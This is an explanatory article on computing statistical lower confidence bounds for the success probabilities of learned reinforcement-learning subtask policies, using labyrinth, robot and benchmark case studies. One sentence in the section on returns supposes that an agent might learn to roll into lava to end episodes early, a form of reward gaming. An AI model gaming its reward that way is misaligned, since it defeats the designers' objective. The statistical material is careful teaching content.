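# Estimating the Success Probability of Learned Subtasks with Statistical Confidence Bounds

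## What a subtask success probability is and what a task-level claim requires of it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, or a probability to each possible action. When the policy is a neural network, nobody can tell how often it will succeed by inspecting it, so the usual way to find out is to run it many times and count the successes.

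In compositional reinforcement learning, the designer cuts a long task into subtasks, trains a separate policy for each, and adds a plan for which policy runs when. An engineer can then test the policies one at a time and compute the reliability of the whole from their success rates. The result is only as accurate as those rates, which come from a finite number of test runs. A policy that succeeded in 98 out of 100 runs may have a true success probability of 0.99 or 0.95, and the difference is large for a chain of such policies.

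### A labyrinth cut into rooms

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind built for a labyrinth. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach a goal square in the bottom left corner with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and the agent fails immediately if it touches any. In the simpler of two versions, the labyrinth is a grid with 1,600 states, one for each combination of position and orientation. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one, so even a well-trained agent risks touching lava when it passes nearby.

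Twelve subtasks cover the labyrinth, and each is a passage through a single room. A subtask has entry conditions (the states where its policy may start), exit conditions (the states the policy must reach), and a time limit. A rollout is one complete run of the policy from an entry state. It succeeds if the agent reaches an exit state in time and fails otherwise, whether the agent touched lava or ran out of steps.

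The success probability of a subtask is the chance that a rollout succeeds. Each entry state has its own success probability, since an agent that enters a room facing the lava may do worse than one that enters facing the door. Neary and colleagues require the policy to reach the target probability from every entry state, even the worst one. They also require that the exit states of one subtask either all lie among the entry states of another or don't overlap with them, so that an agent leaving a room can always start the same set of next rooms.

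### The high-level model and Theorem 1

To reason about the whole labyrinth, the same paper uses a much smaller model of it, called the high-level model. Its nodes are groups of states from which the same subtasks are available, together with a goal node and a failure node. If the agent begins subtask c, the model moves to the next node with probability p_c and to the failure node, which it can never leave, with probability 1 − p_c. A meta-policy chooses which subtask to run at each node. The model is a parametric Markov decision process, a decision model whose transition probabilities are adjustable. For a fixed route through several subtasks, the model's probability of reaching the goal is the product of their p_c.

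By Theorem 1, if every subtask policy succeeds with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states, then the real labyrinth system completes the task with at least the probability that this model gives under the same meta-policy.

On a route through two rooms, the first policy reaches an exit with probability at least p_1. The second policy's success probability may depend on the state in which the agent exits, but it is at least p_2 from all of these states. The two policies therefore succeed in sequence with probability at least p_1 × p_2, and the same argument extends to any number of rooms. If a meta-policy mixes several routes, their contributions add up. The subtasks need not be statistically independent, because each bound holds even for the worst-case starting state.

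The theorem therefore requires a true lower bound on the success probability from every entry state, and an average over entry states is not enough. Suppose a room has ten entry states, and its policy always succeeds from nine of them but only half the time from the tenth. Rollouts from randomly chosen entry states will show a success rate of about 0.95. But if the previous room's policy always delivers the agent to the tenth state, the success rate in the full task will be 0.5 for this room.

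Multiplying the probabilities also means that each policy must be more reliable than the route as a whole. Five policies that each succeed 95% of the time give a route that succeeds 77% of the time. For the route to succeed 95% of the time, each policy must succeed about 99% of the time.

### What the labyrinth experiment measured

Neary and colleagues set the requirements with an optimisation program, which looks for the values of p_c with the smallest sum that still allow some meta-policy to reach the goal with probability 0.95. In each round of training, the algorithm picks a subtask, for instance the one furthest below its requirement, and trains its policy for 50,000 steps. It then runs the policy 300 times from entry states drawn uniformly at random. The share of successes becomes the new estimate in the model, and the optimiser uses it to revise the requirements. Once a policy has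 trained for 500,000 steps, its training stops and its requirement may not exceed its latest estimate.

The first plan was the shortest route, four subtasks straight down through the rooms with lava. After 600,000 total training steps, the model set the required success probability at 0.97 for two of these subtasks and 1.00, to two decimals, for the other two. One of the subtasks at 0.97 was the upper lava room, whose policy had an estimated success rate of only 0.88, or about 264 successes in 300, when its training budget ran out. Even with perfect policies for the other three subtasks, the route's estimated success probability could not exceed 0.88. The optimiser switched to a detour of five subtasks that avoids the lava, each with a required success probability of about 0.99. Once the five policies met that requirement, the success probability of the whole task rose above 0.95.

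The complete system's observed success rate, measured at regular intervals, stayed close to the model's prediction throughout training. Results from ten runs with different random seeds varied considerably in the middle of training, mostly because of the lava room, where the policy reached a success rate of roughly 0.8 in some runs and learned nothing useful in others. By 1.4 million training steps, the measured success rates of all ten systems met the task requirement. Results were similar in a second version of the labyrinth, in which the agent rolls a ball with simulated physics.

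The comparison is a useful test of whether the model still predicts well with estimates in place of lower bounds. It does, within the precision of the measurement. A success rate near 0.95 over 300 runs has a standard error of about 0.013, so a system with a true success probability of 0.94 would have looked much the same as one with 0.95. Neary and colleagues present the comparison as an empirical validation of Theorem 1, which is not quite right, because the theorem has a proof and its premise concerns lower bounds that they did not measure.

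### Good enough for planning, short of a guarantee

The paper describes the rollout results as only rough estimates of the lower bound, particularly in the ball-rolling version, where each subtask has infinitely many entry states, but as sufficient for high-level decisions. It also mentions that a high-confidence range can be obtained with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that turns a number of rollouts into a margin of error. The experiments use the plain success rates in the model.

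This holds up well as a judgement about planning. The decision that mattered was to give up on the lava room. A policy with a true success probability of 0.97 would fail about 9 times in 300 rollouts, but the policy there failed about 36 times, far more than bad luck would plausibly produce. Errors of about a percentage point elsewhere might have sent some training effort to the wrong room, but later rounds could have corrected that.

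The claim that the finished system succeeds with probability at least 0.95 has weaker support, because five rates of 0.99 multiply to 0.951, which leaves almost no margin for error. A policy whose true success probability is 0.98 will show 297 or more successes in 300 rollouts about 15% of the time, and five such policies make a system that succeeds only about 90% of the time. The training loop adds to the problem because it estimates again after every round and can stop on a lucky result. Hoeffding's inequality would not have supported the claim at this sample size either. At 95% confidence, it subtracts about 0.07 from a rate estimated from 300 rollouts, so even 300 successes out of 300 would support a lower bound of only 0.93.

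A later study with a real vehicle takes the same step from estimates to a conclusion. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) trained policies to drive a Warthog, an unmanned ground robot, to a goal location with probability at least 0.95. They estimated each subtask's success probability from 100 rollouts in a simplified simulator. Of the six subtasks on the chosen route, five matched their requirements and one had an estimate of 0.90 against a required 0.95. After further training, that estimate rose to 1.00, and they concluded that the composed system would satisfy the task specification. The printed requirements multiply to only 0.90, so the conclusion depends on the estimates, which multiply to 0.951. This is again barely above the required probability, now with a third as many rollouts per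 subtask as in the earlier study. A policy with a true success probability of 0.98 has a 13% chance of succeeding in all 100 rollouts.

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, extend the framework to teams of agents with different abilities and explicitly define a subtask's success probability as the lowest value over its entry states. They too use success rates from rollouts for this value, but they state that such rates are not certified lower bounds on the worst case. They add that Hoeffding's inequality can account for sampling uncertainty, but that certification also needs a bound that holds across the whole entry set.

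Other work has used bounds from the start. *VeRecycle* (2025), a method for reusing guarantees after part of a system's environment has changed, certifies a route only if every policy on it has a certificate that proves a threshold and the product of these thresholds meets the threshold for the whole task. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the labyrinth work because its evidence also consists of rollouts, but its final calculation uses only lower confidence bounds, not raw averages.

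### A bound and its confidence level

A point estimate is a best guess, and it is too high about as often as it is too low. The tester computes a lower confidence bound from the same rollouts, but sets it low enough that it rarely exceeds the true value. The tester chooses how rarely by setting the confidence level.

Suppose one of the five policies on the detour succeeds in 297 of 300 independent rollouts. The point estimate of its success probability is 0.99. The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution of the success count, gives a lower bound of 0.974 at 95% confidence. The claim about the policy is that it succeeds at least 97.4% of the time, and the 95% describes how reliably the method produces a valid bound. If a large number of testers each ran 300 fresh rollouts of this policy and computed a bound the same way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or below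 the true success probability. The 95% is therefore not the policy's success rate, and a tester can choose a different confidence level without changing the policy. Choosing 99%, for example, lowers the bound to 0.967.

If all five policies had the same record, their estimates would multiply to 0.951 and appear to meet the task requirement, but their bounds would multiply to only about 0.88. This product does not automatically hold with 95% confidence, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong, and a task-level claim must divide the allowed error among all five. The system may succeed at least 95% of the time, but these rollouts are too few to establish it. With random starts, each bound also covers only the average over the states that the tester drew from, so a claim about every entry state needs a separate argument.

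### Notation

Neary and colleagues use the same symbol, p_c, for a model parameter whose value may be either an estimate from rollouts or a requirement from the optimiser. The symbols below distinguish the two, with values from the example of 297 successes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p_i | True success probability of a fixed policy on subtask i; for Theorem 1, the lowest value over the entry states | unknown |
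| q_i = 1 − p_i | Failure probability | unknown |
| p̂_i = k/n | Point estimate from k successes in n rollouts | 297/300 = 0.99 |
| r_i | Required probability, which the task-level argument demands of subtask i | about 0.99 |
| L_i | Lower confidence bound | 0.974 |
| 1 − α_i | Confidence level of that bound | 95% |
| α | Error budget: the total allowed chance that the task-level claim is wrong because of unlucky data, of which α_i is the share for subtask i | depends on the claim |

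A subtask passes when L_i is at least r_i. In the example it does not pass, although p̂_i is as large as r_i.

The meaning of δ varies between papers. In the labyrinth paper, δ is the allowed probability that the task fails, so a requirement of 0.95 corresponds to δ = 0.05. The Warthog paper first uses δ the same way, but its experiment uses δ for the required success probability and sets δ = 0.95. In statistics and learning theory, δ more often stands for the chance that a bound is wrong, which is α in the table. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* instead uses β to control the risk that a bound for a single task fails, and ε to limit the probability that a newly drawn task falls short of the certified performance. Depending on the paper's definition, a guarantee "with δ = 0.05" may therefore mean that the robot fails at most one time in twenty, or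 that up to one in twenty such guarantees is false.

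## Setting up rollouts that count as valid trials

The bounds quoted for 297 successes in 300 rollouts come from the binomial distribution. If each of n rollouts succeeds with the same probability p, and no rollout influences another, the chance of exactly k successes is

P(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k rollouts succeed. The total alone doesn't reveal whether these conditions held. A count of 297 looks the same whether it came from 300 separate trials or from a few trials repeated many times, so the tester has to secure the conditions when setting up the test.

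### The protocol

1. Freeze the policy, so that every rollout tests the same p. Training stops, and so does anything else that changes behaviour, such as the running averages that many agents use to rescale their observations. A policy that chooses actions at random must do so in the test exactly as it will in use.
2. Define success as a yes/no event that the test software can decide within the time limit.
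3. Fix the probability distribution that supplies the entry states. The measured p is an average over this distribution, so changing it changes p.
4. Draw a new entry state and new random noise for every rollout, and reset the simulator completely in between. This makes the rollouts independent.
5. Choose the number of rollouts, or a stopping rule that the statistical method allows for, before seeing any results. A tester who continues until the success rate looks good will report lucky streaks too often.
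6. Count timeouts and crashes as failures. Suppose 300 rollouts give 285 successes, 3 ordinary failures and 12 simulator crashes. Discarding the crashes raises the success rate from 0.95 to 0.99, and a crash is often the policy's doing, for example when a violent collision breaks the physics calculation.

The binomial model can hold even when entry states differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy always succeeds from nine-tenths of its entry states and always fails from the rest. If each rollout draws its own entry state, each has a 90% chance of success before the draw, and the outcomes are independent. Theorem 1 requires the success probability from the worst entry state, though, so when the entry set is small, it is better to test every state separately. This takes many rollouts, since even 30 successes in 30 rollouts from one state support a lower bound of only 0.905 for that state at 95%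 confidence.

A less obvious problem is that the evaluation software may not apply the intended definition of success. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, the software was meant to check that the goal condition held for 300 steps, but another part of the software stopped each run at the first step that met the goal. In one task, the robot had to put away a block, and the software recorded a success while the block was still falling at about 1.7 metres per second.

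In a chain of subtasks, the next policy takes over at the first exit state, so it is correct to stop the rollout there. The exit conditions must then include everything the next policy relies on. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the labyrinth study, does this for the rolling ball, which must be within 0.5 metres of a set point and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. The falling block would have exceeded such a speed limit.

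### Ten entry states with thirty rollouts each

Running many rollouts from the same few entry states can produce a false confidence bound. A tester might do this because resetting a robot or simulator to a new state takes effort. Suppose the tester picks ten entry states at random and runs the policy above, which always fails from a tenth of its entry states, 30 times from each. The chance that all ten states are good ones is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they are, the tester sees 300 successes in 300 rollouts and computes a lower bound of 0.990 at 95% confidence, although the true success probability is 0.90. The method therefore produces a false bound about 35% of the time instead of at most 5%. With 300 freshly drawn entry states, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

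The 29 repeats from each state added no information, because the first rollout already showed what their outcome would be. The effective sample size is therefore 10, and ten successes in ten trials support a lower bound of only 0.74 on the success probability.

Most policies are less extreme, and statisticians describe the in-between cases with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. It is 0 if rollouts from the same state resemble each other no more than rollouts from different states, and 1 if they always agree. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out, the effective sample size with m rollouts per state is approximately

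n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is only 0.1, 300 rollouts from ten states are worth about 77 independent ones. If the policy always succeeds from 80% of the states and succeeds half the time from the others, ρ is 0.44 and the 300 rollouts are worth about 22. The correlation can be high in practice. *SIPO* (2026) describes a training method for agents whose rollouts branch from shared beginnings, and reports a correlation of 0.385 between the returns of rollouts on the same early branch. If ρ were 0.385, 300 rollouts from ten states would be worth about 25 independent ones.

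The formula is useful for planning a test, but it does not fix a flawed one. It describes the variance of the success rate, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that using n_eff in a binomial calculation is only a rough approximation. The tester would also have to know ρ, which is hard to estimate from ten states. If all ten happen to be good, the data show no sign of correlation. Drawing a new state for each rollout avoids the problem.

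The layout of a test does not always show whether it has this flaw. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares robot policies, runs 30 episodes with each of 10 random seeds on one benchmark and treats the 300 outcomes as independent. A seed only initialises a random number generator, so the 30 episodes may still start from 30 different states, in which case pooling them does no harm. On another benchmark, it runs 50 episodes from a fixed list of 50 starting states. Repeating the list would add no new states, and with a deterministic policy and simulator it would reproduce the first 50 outcomes exactly.

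### CORE-RL: 10,000 fresh episodes per setting

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test that follows this protocol closely. A buyer who cannot look inside a vendor's policy has to accept or reject it based on its behaviour. The test covers whole tasks rather than subtasks, but the trials have the same form.

One study trained and then froze twelve policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three simulated robot environments. The algorithms were standard PPO and TRPO, plus a "Lagrangian" variant of each that penalises safety violations during training. Every test setting had 10,000 episodes, each beginning with a full reset, an independently drawn initial state and independent noise. An episode counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or accumulates more than 100 units of safety cost. A policy passes if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure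 probability is at most 5%, with an overall confidence of 90% across each group of noise settings.

Without added noise, two of the twelve passed. The table shows them with three of the others.

| Environment | Policy | Missed goal | Over safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | pass |
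| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |
| Car | PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | fail |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.58% | 79.72% | 80.93% | 81.82% | fail |

PPO never missed the goal in the car environment, so counting only missed goals would have given it a perfect score. A subtask with an unsafe region also needs a definition of failure that includes both missing the exit and entering the unsafe region, so a rollout that reaches the exit after touching lava counts as a failure.

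The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the car had an observed failure rate below 5% but did not pass, because its upper bound was slightly above 5%. When GS and colleagues added a little noise to its actions, it passed, with a failure rate of 4.44% and a bound of 4.93%. The noise probably didn't help. At 10,000 episodes the standard error of such a rate is about 0.2 percentage points, and a separate batch with unchanged physics gave 4.81%. Close to the threshold, whether a policy passes depends on chance, and the confidence level limits only how often a policy with a true failure rate above 5% passes.

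Each policy came from a single training run, so the results describe these twelve policies and don't rank the algorithms. Each bound applies only to one frozen set of network weights, because retraining produces a new policy with an unknown p.

### Why returns and critic values are no substitute

Testing a policy requires separate rollouts, even though training already records each episode's return, the sum of its rewards. An average over recent training episodes mixes many versions of the policy, most of them older than the one the tester wants to certify. This problem remains even in the gridworld labyrinth, where the reward is 1 at an exit and 0 otherwise, so an episode's undiscounted return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

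In most other settings, the return does not equal the success probability. For the rolling ball, Neary and colleagues subtract a small amount at every step in proportion to the distance from the exit, and subtract 1 more if the ball touches lava. Without the lava penalty, the agent might have learned to roll into the lava to end its episodes early. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, also makes the return differ from the success probability. With the labyrinth's discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps has an expected discounted return of 0.37.

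A policy with a higher return can also fail more often. In CORE-RL's point environment with slight action noise, the TRPO policy had the highest mean reward of the four policies (27.0) and the highest failure rate (12.1%). TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean reward of 21.7 and failed in 3.1% of episodes.

A more tempting substitute is a critic, a second neural network trained alongside the policy to predict future reward from a given state. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats each robot skill as a single decision with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a perfect critic's output would equal the success probability. Agia multiplies the critic outputs along a sequence of skills and searches for the actions with the highest product. On two of the simpler tasks, this method nearly matched the success rate of a planner that could test its plans in the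 true simulator, and it ran about 10,000 times faster.

That makes critics useful for planning, which only requires ranking the options well, but a guarantee requires an accurate value. Agia also warns that critics can give spuriously high values for states unlike those in training, and adds an uncertainty estimate to filter them out. Searching for high values makes these errors more likely to affect which option is chosen. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a robot chose the action its critic rated highest among N candidates. As N grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen action rose steadily while the actual success rate collapsed.

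Other errors come from the training method, and their direction varies. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) proves that one family of goal-reaching critics overestimates success when failures cut episodes short. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) links to underestimation. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that critics trained with PPO, the algorithm also used for the labyrinth policies, tend to give similar values to states whose true values differ. Its reference was the success rate over repeated runs of the policy from a fixed state. If rollouts are needed to check the critic, the tester may as well base the bound on them.

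### Direct starts and full task runs

A tester can collect trials for a subtask either by placing the agent in a state from the entry set or by running the whole task many times and recording what happens each time the agent reaches the subtask.

With direct starts, the tester can run as many trials of each subtask as they want, including trials from rare entry states. They can also test a subtask before the other policies exist, and the results apply to any route that uses the subtask. However, the chosen distribution of entry states may differ from the one the previous policy produces.

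Full runs have the right distribution automatically, but each failure ends the run, so later subtasks get fewer trials. If five policies each succeed 90% of the time, 300 full runs give the fifth about 197 trials. If the first policy succeeds only half the time, the second gets about 150. The binomial model still holds for the runs that reach a given subtask, provided the runs are independent and each attempts it only once. Several attempts in the same run share a history, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory in which robots work through a series of jobs without resets, recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence between its jobs.

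*DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, reports this kind of data as a pass rate for each stage, counted only over episodes that reached the stage. Multiplying the pass rates gives the success rate of the whole task. If 290, 280 and 270 of 300 runs complete the first, second and third stage, the product is 290/300 × 280/290 × 270/280 = 270/300. A tester who has only full runs of one route can therefore compute a bound on its success probability directly from the 270 successes in 300 runs. Splitting the runs into subtasks shows where they fail, but it adds no evidence about the whole route.

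The two methods can give very different results for the same policy. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) tested robot skills from saved starting states and found high success rates, such as 28 out of 29 for picking up an object and 7 out of 7 for opening a door. The same trained networks became unreliable when they started where another skill had stopped. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because a vision-language model with human review scored the single skills, while a formal test scored the full tasks. The samples are also small, and 7 successes in 7 trials support a lower bound of only 0.65. Still, a handover can cause a failure, as in one task in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, where a grasp pushed a drawer closed and left the arm in a position that none of the drawer-opening policies could handle.

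Theorem 1 rules out such a shortfall, so if a clear one appears, some exit states lie outside the next entry set or the bound does not hold for every entry state. It makes sense to use direct starts for the main count and a smaller set of full runs as a check. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) does this kind of check by comparing each skill's success rate within the chain with its rate alone.

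That study also uses a compromise for training. It runs one skill many times, saves the complete simulator state at each success, and starts the next skill from states drawn at random from this collection. Testers could do the same, with two precautions. The collection must be large, because 300 draws from 50 saved states would again repeat entry states, and the tester must rebuild it whenever the earlier policy changes.

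### Simulator and hardware

A bound computed from simulator rollouts applies only to the simulator. Even if the rollouts meet every condition of the binomial model, the bound may not hold for a machine whose sensors or surroundings differ from those in the simulator.

In the CORE-RL results, failure rates differ greatly even between two versions of one simulator. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the ant robot failed in 0.81% of episodes with perfect sensors and in 92% with mild random noise in its observations. In the car environment, a change of layout that GS and colleagues call "mild" raised the failure rate of TRPO-Lagrangian from 4.6% to 18.9%, and that of PPO from 19.5% to 90.9%. Each figure comes from 10,000 episodes, so chance cannot explain these differences.

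The Warthog study by Neary and colleagues tests policies at three levels. The first is a fast simulator that models only the robot's motion and gives the policy the robot's exact position. The second runs the robot's complete control software with simulated sensor noise and message delays, but it runs no faster than real time, so it is too slow for training. The third is the physical robot.

The team ran the 100 rollouts per subtask in the fast simulator, drawing entry states uniformly from within 3 metres and 0.5 radians of a set position and heading. They ran the whole route five times in the detailed simulator and four times on the robot. The robot completed the task, and the paths from all nine runs were almost indistinguishable. However, so few runs are weak evidence about a success probability. Even if every run succeeded, the lower bound would be only 0.55 from five runs and 0.47 from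 four, compared with 0.97 for a subtask that succeeded in all 100 fast rollouts.

The team then put a barricade in the robot's path. In the fast simulator, the success rate of the blocked subtask fell to zero, and the planner chose a route around the other side of the building. The team trained four new policies until each met its requirement in the fast simulator, and the new route succeeded in all five runs in the detailed simulator. On the real robot, the route failed because the policy for subtask c8 never turned the robot to the required heading. Neither simulator reproduced how the robot turns on loose gravel, which probably caused the failure.

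More simulator rollouts would not have revealed this, because c8 did succeed in simulation. A few hardware runs exposed it because the policy failed every time. If it had failed on one attempt in twenty, there would have been an 81% chance of seeing no failure in four runs. The team relaxed the heading requirements for c8 and retrained it along with the subtasks before and after it, whose exit and entry conditions had changed too. The robot then completed the route consistently. Any such change makes earlier counts for the affected subtasks obsolete, because those counts describe different policies and different success events.

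Hardware trials are harder to keep independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that trials may be correlated if they share a setup or operator, or run continuously. Thirty runs in one afternoon share the same battery, lighting and camera position, much as 30 rollouts can share an entry state. Spreading the trials over several sessions helps.

The people who set up and score these trials may have a particular result in mind. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) collects practices such as writing down the success criteria beforehand, having someone who didn't write them score the runs, and using image overlays to reproduce the planned starting positions. One protocol it describes calls for 50 rollouts per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, but the protocol's designers did not derive these numbers. The survey itself estimates that measuring a success rate to within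 ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts.

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines simulated and real trials into a confidence interval for real-world performance. It first defines the distribution of real conditions to which the interval applies, including objects, lighting and starting positions. It also requires the interval to be valid for any finite number of real trials, however inaccurate the simulator is.

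## Turning success counts into a lower confidence bound

A test that follows the protocol produces k successes in n rollouts. If the success probability p were known, the binomial formula would give the chance of each possible count. Computing a lower confidence bound L works in the other direction, from the observed count to a value that has at most an α chance of exceeding p.

Several common formulas compute a lower bound from success counts, and their results for the same 300 rollouts can differ by seven percentage points. Some produce false bounds far more often than α allows. A method's coverage, the probability that its bound is correct, varies with p. Because the tester doesn't know p, coverage must be at least 1 − α for every p. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such a method sound.

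### The Hoeffding bound

The simplest sound method subtracts a fixed margin from the observed success rate p̂ = k/n. It rests on an inequality that Okamoto proved for success counts in 1959 and Hoeffding extended to other bounded quantities in 1963. For any margin ε > 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The proof has four steps.

1. Let S be the number of successes. For any t > 0, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(t(S − np)) is at least e^(tnε). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The probability is therefore at most e^(−tnε) times the mean of e^(t(S − np)).
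2. Since the rollouts are independent, this mean is the product of n equal factors, one for each rollout. Each factor is the mean of e^(t(X − p)), where X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. Hoeffding's lemma puts each factor at no more than e^(t²/8). This holds for any quantity that stays between 0 and 1.
4. The product is then at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε). The choice t = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²).

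Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ε gives the margin, and with it the bound:

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

L exceeds p only if p̂ exceeds p by more than the margin, which happens with probability at most α. For 300 rollouts, the margin is 0.071 at 95% confidence and 0.088 at 99%, regardless of the number of successes.

Many papers use ln(2/α) instead of ln(1/α) because they compute an interval with a lower and an upper limit, and assign half of the allowed error α to each. Claiming that a policy's success probability is at least some value requires only the lower limit, so all of α can go to that limit. With ln(2/α), the 95% margin for 300 rollouts would be 0.078.

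### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that works directly with the binomial distribution. For each candidate value of p, it computes the probability of a success count at least as high as the one observed. With 297 successes in 300 rollouts, that probability is 65% if p is 0.99, 15% if p is 0.98, about 5% if p is 0.974, and 2% if p is 0.97. A tester who allows a 5% error rejects every candidate below 0.974, which is the lower bound.

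In general, L is the value at which the upper tail of the binomial distribution, the chance of k or more successes, equals α:

Σ C(n, j) × L^j × (1 − L)^(n − j) = α, where j runs from k to n.

If there are no successes at all, L is 0.

The method is sound because the chance that L exceeds the true p is below α. The chance of k or more successes rises with the success probability, and it equals α when that probability is L. So L exceeds p exactly when the chance of k or more successes, computed at p, is below α. Let k* be the smallest count that meets this condition. The bound is then false exactly when the tester observes k* or more successes, and by the choice of k* the chance of that is below α. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for every n and p.

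Solving the equation by hand is tedious, but statistical software contains the answer as a quantile of the Beta distribution. Imagine drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. Each is below L with probability L, so the number of draws below L has a binomial distribution, just like the number of successes. At least k of them are below L exactly when the k-th smallest is below L, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The tail sum is therefore the probability that a Beta(k, n − k + 1) variable lies below L, which gives

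L = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 297, 4) returns 0.974. Software that reports a two-sided interval uses α/2 instead of α, as do the formulas in most papers, and would give 0.971 for the same count. That is still a valid lower bound, but slightly weaker than the data allow.

When every rollout succeeds, only one term of the tail sum remains, L^n = α, so

L = α^(1/n).

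For 300 successes in 300 rollouts this is 0.05^(1/300) = 0.990 at 95% confidence and 0.01^(1/300) = 0.985 at 99%.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive the same bound for robot policies, stated as an upper limit on the failure probability. Subtracting their limit from 1 gives L. The result depends only on the success count, the number of rollouts and the confidence level, whatever the robot. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep its torso within a given height range, computing 1,000 bounds at 80% confidence, each from a fresh batch of 100 rollouts. Some of the bounds were false, but no more than a fifth, as expected at this confidence level.

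Clopper and Pearson's method is often called "exact", which is a little misleading because its coverage is usually higher than the stated level. The number of successes is a whole number, so the bound moves in jumps. With 300 trials and a true success probability of p = 0.99, the 95% lower bound exceeds p only if every trial succeeds, which has a probability of 4.9%. At p = 0.985, the bound is still wrong only if every trial succeeds, but the probability of that is 1.1%. Vincent and colleagues point out that no method can improve on the one-sided bound unless it adds randomness of its own. Methods that add randomness can match the stated level exactly, but two testers with identical data may then report different bounds, which would be hard to defend in a safety case.

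### Three counts under both methods

The table shows the results of both methods for a perfect record, the 297 successes in the earlier example, and the 264 successes in the labyrinth's lava room.

| Successes | p̂ | Hoeffding, 95% | Hoeffding, 99% | Clopper-Pearson, 95% | Clopper-Pearson, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300/300 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| 297/300 | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.902 | 0.974 | 0.967 |
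| 264/300 | 0.880 | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.830 |

The choice of bound hardly matters for the lava room, whose policy falls far short of the required 0.97 under either one. It matters much more for the perfect record, where the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 7.1% under Hoeffding and 1.0% under Clopper-Pearson. For five subtasks with perfect records, the lower bounds on success multiply to 0.69 under Hoeffding and 0.95 under Clopper-Pearson, even before the tester divides the error budget among them.

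Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% lowers the Clopper-Pearson bound for the perfect record by only half a percentage point, while switching from Clopper-Pearson to Hoeffding at the same confidence level lowers the bound by six points.

### Why the Hoeffding margin is too wide near 1

The cause is step 3 of the proof. The outcome of a single rollout has variance p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 0.5. Hoeffding's lemma uses this maximum for every p, which is where the 8 in t²/8 comes from. At p = 0.99 the true variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, so the observed success rate scatters about a fifth as widely as at p = 0.5. The margin is the same at both values of p. For 300 rollouts at 95% confidence, it is 2.4 standard errors wide at p = 0.5 and 12 at p = 0.99.

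At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding lower bound from 300 rollouts can never be higher than 0.929. For any policy with a true success probability above that, the bound always holds, so the tester gets 100% confidence instead of the requested 95%, but the bound is too low to be useful.

Using the exact mean in step 3 instead of the lemma's limit removes most of the slack. The lower bound is then 0.969 for 297 successes. When every trial succeeds, it is exactly α^(1/n), the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

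Bennett's and Bernstein's well-known inequalities take the variance into account, but the tester doesn't know the variance, because it depends on the p that the tester is trying to bound. The only safe value to insert is 1/4. In *What Are the Odds?*, a survey of such methods, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove that with this value Bennett's inequality always does worse than Hoeffding's. Bernstein's does worse still. Newer inequalities estimate the variance from the data, but they beat Hoeffding's only for p away from 0.5, and in practice only for large n.

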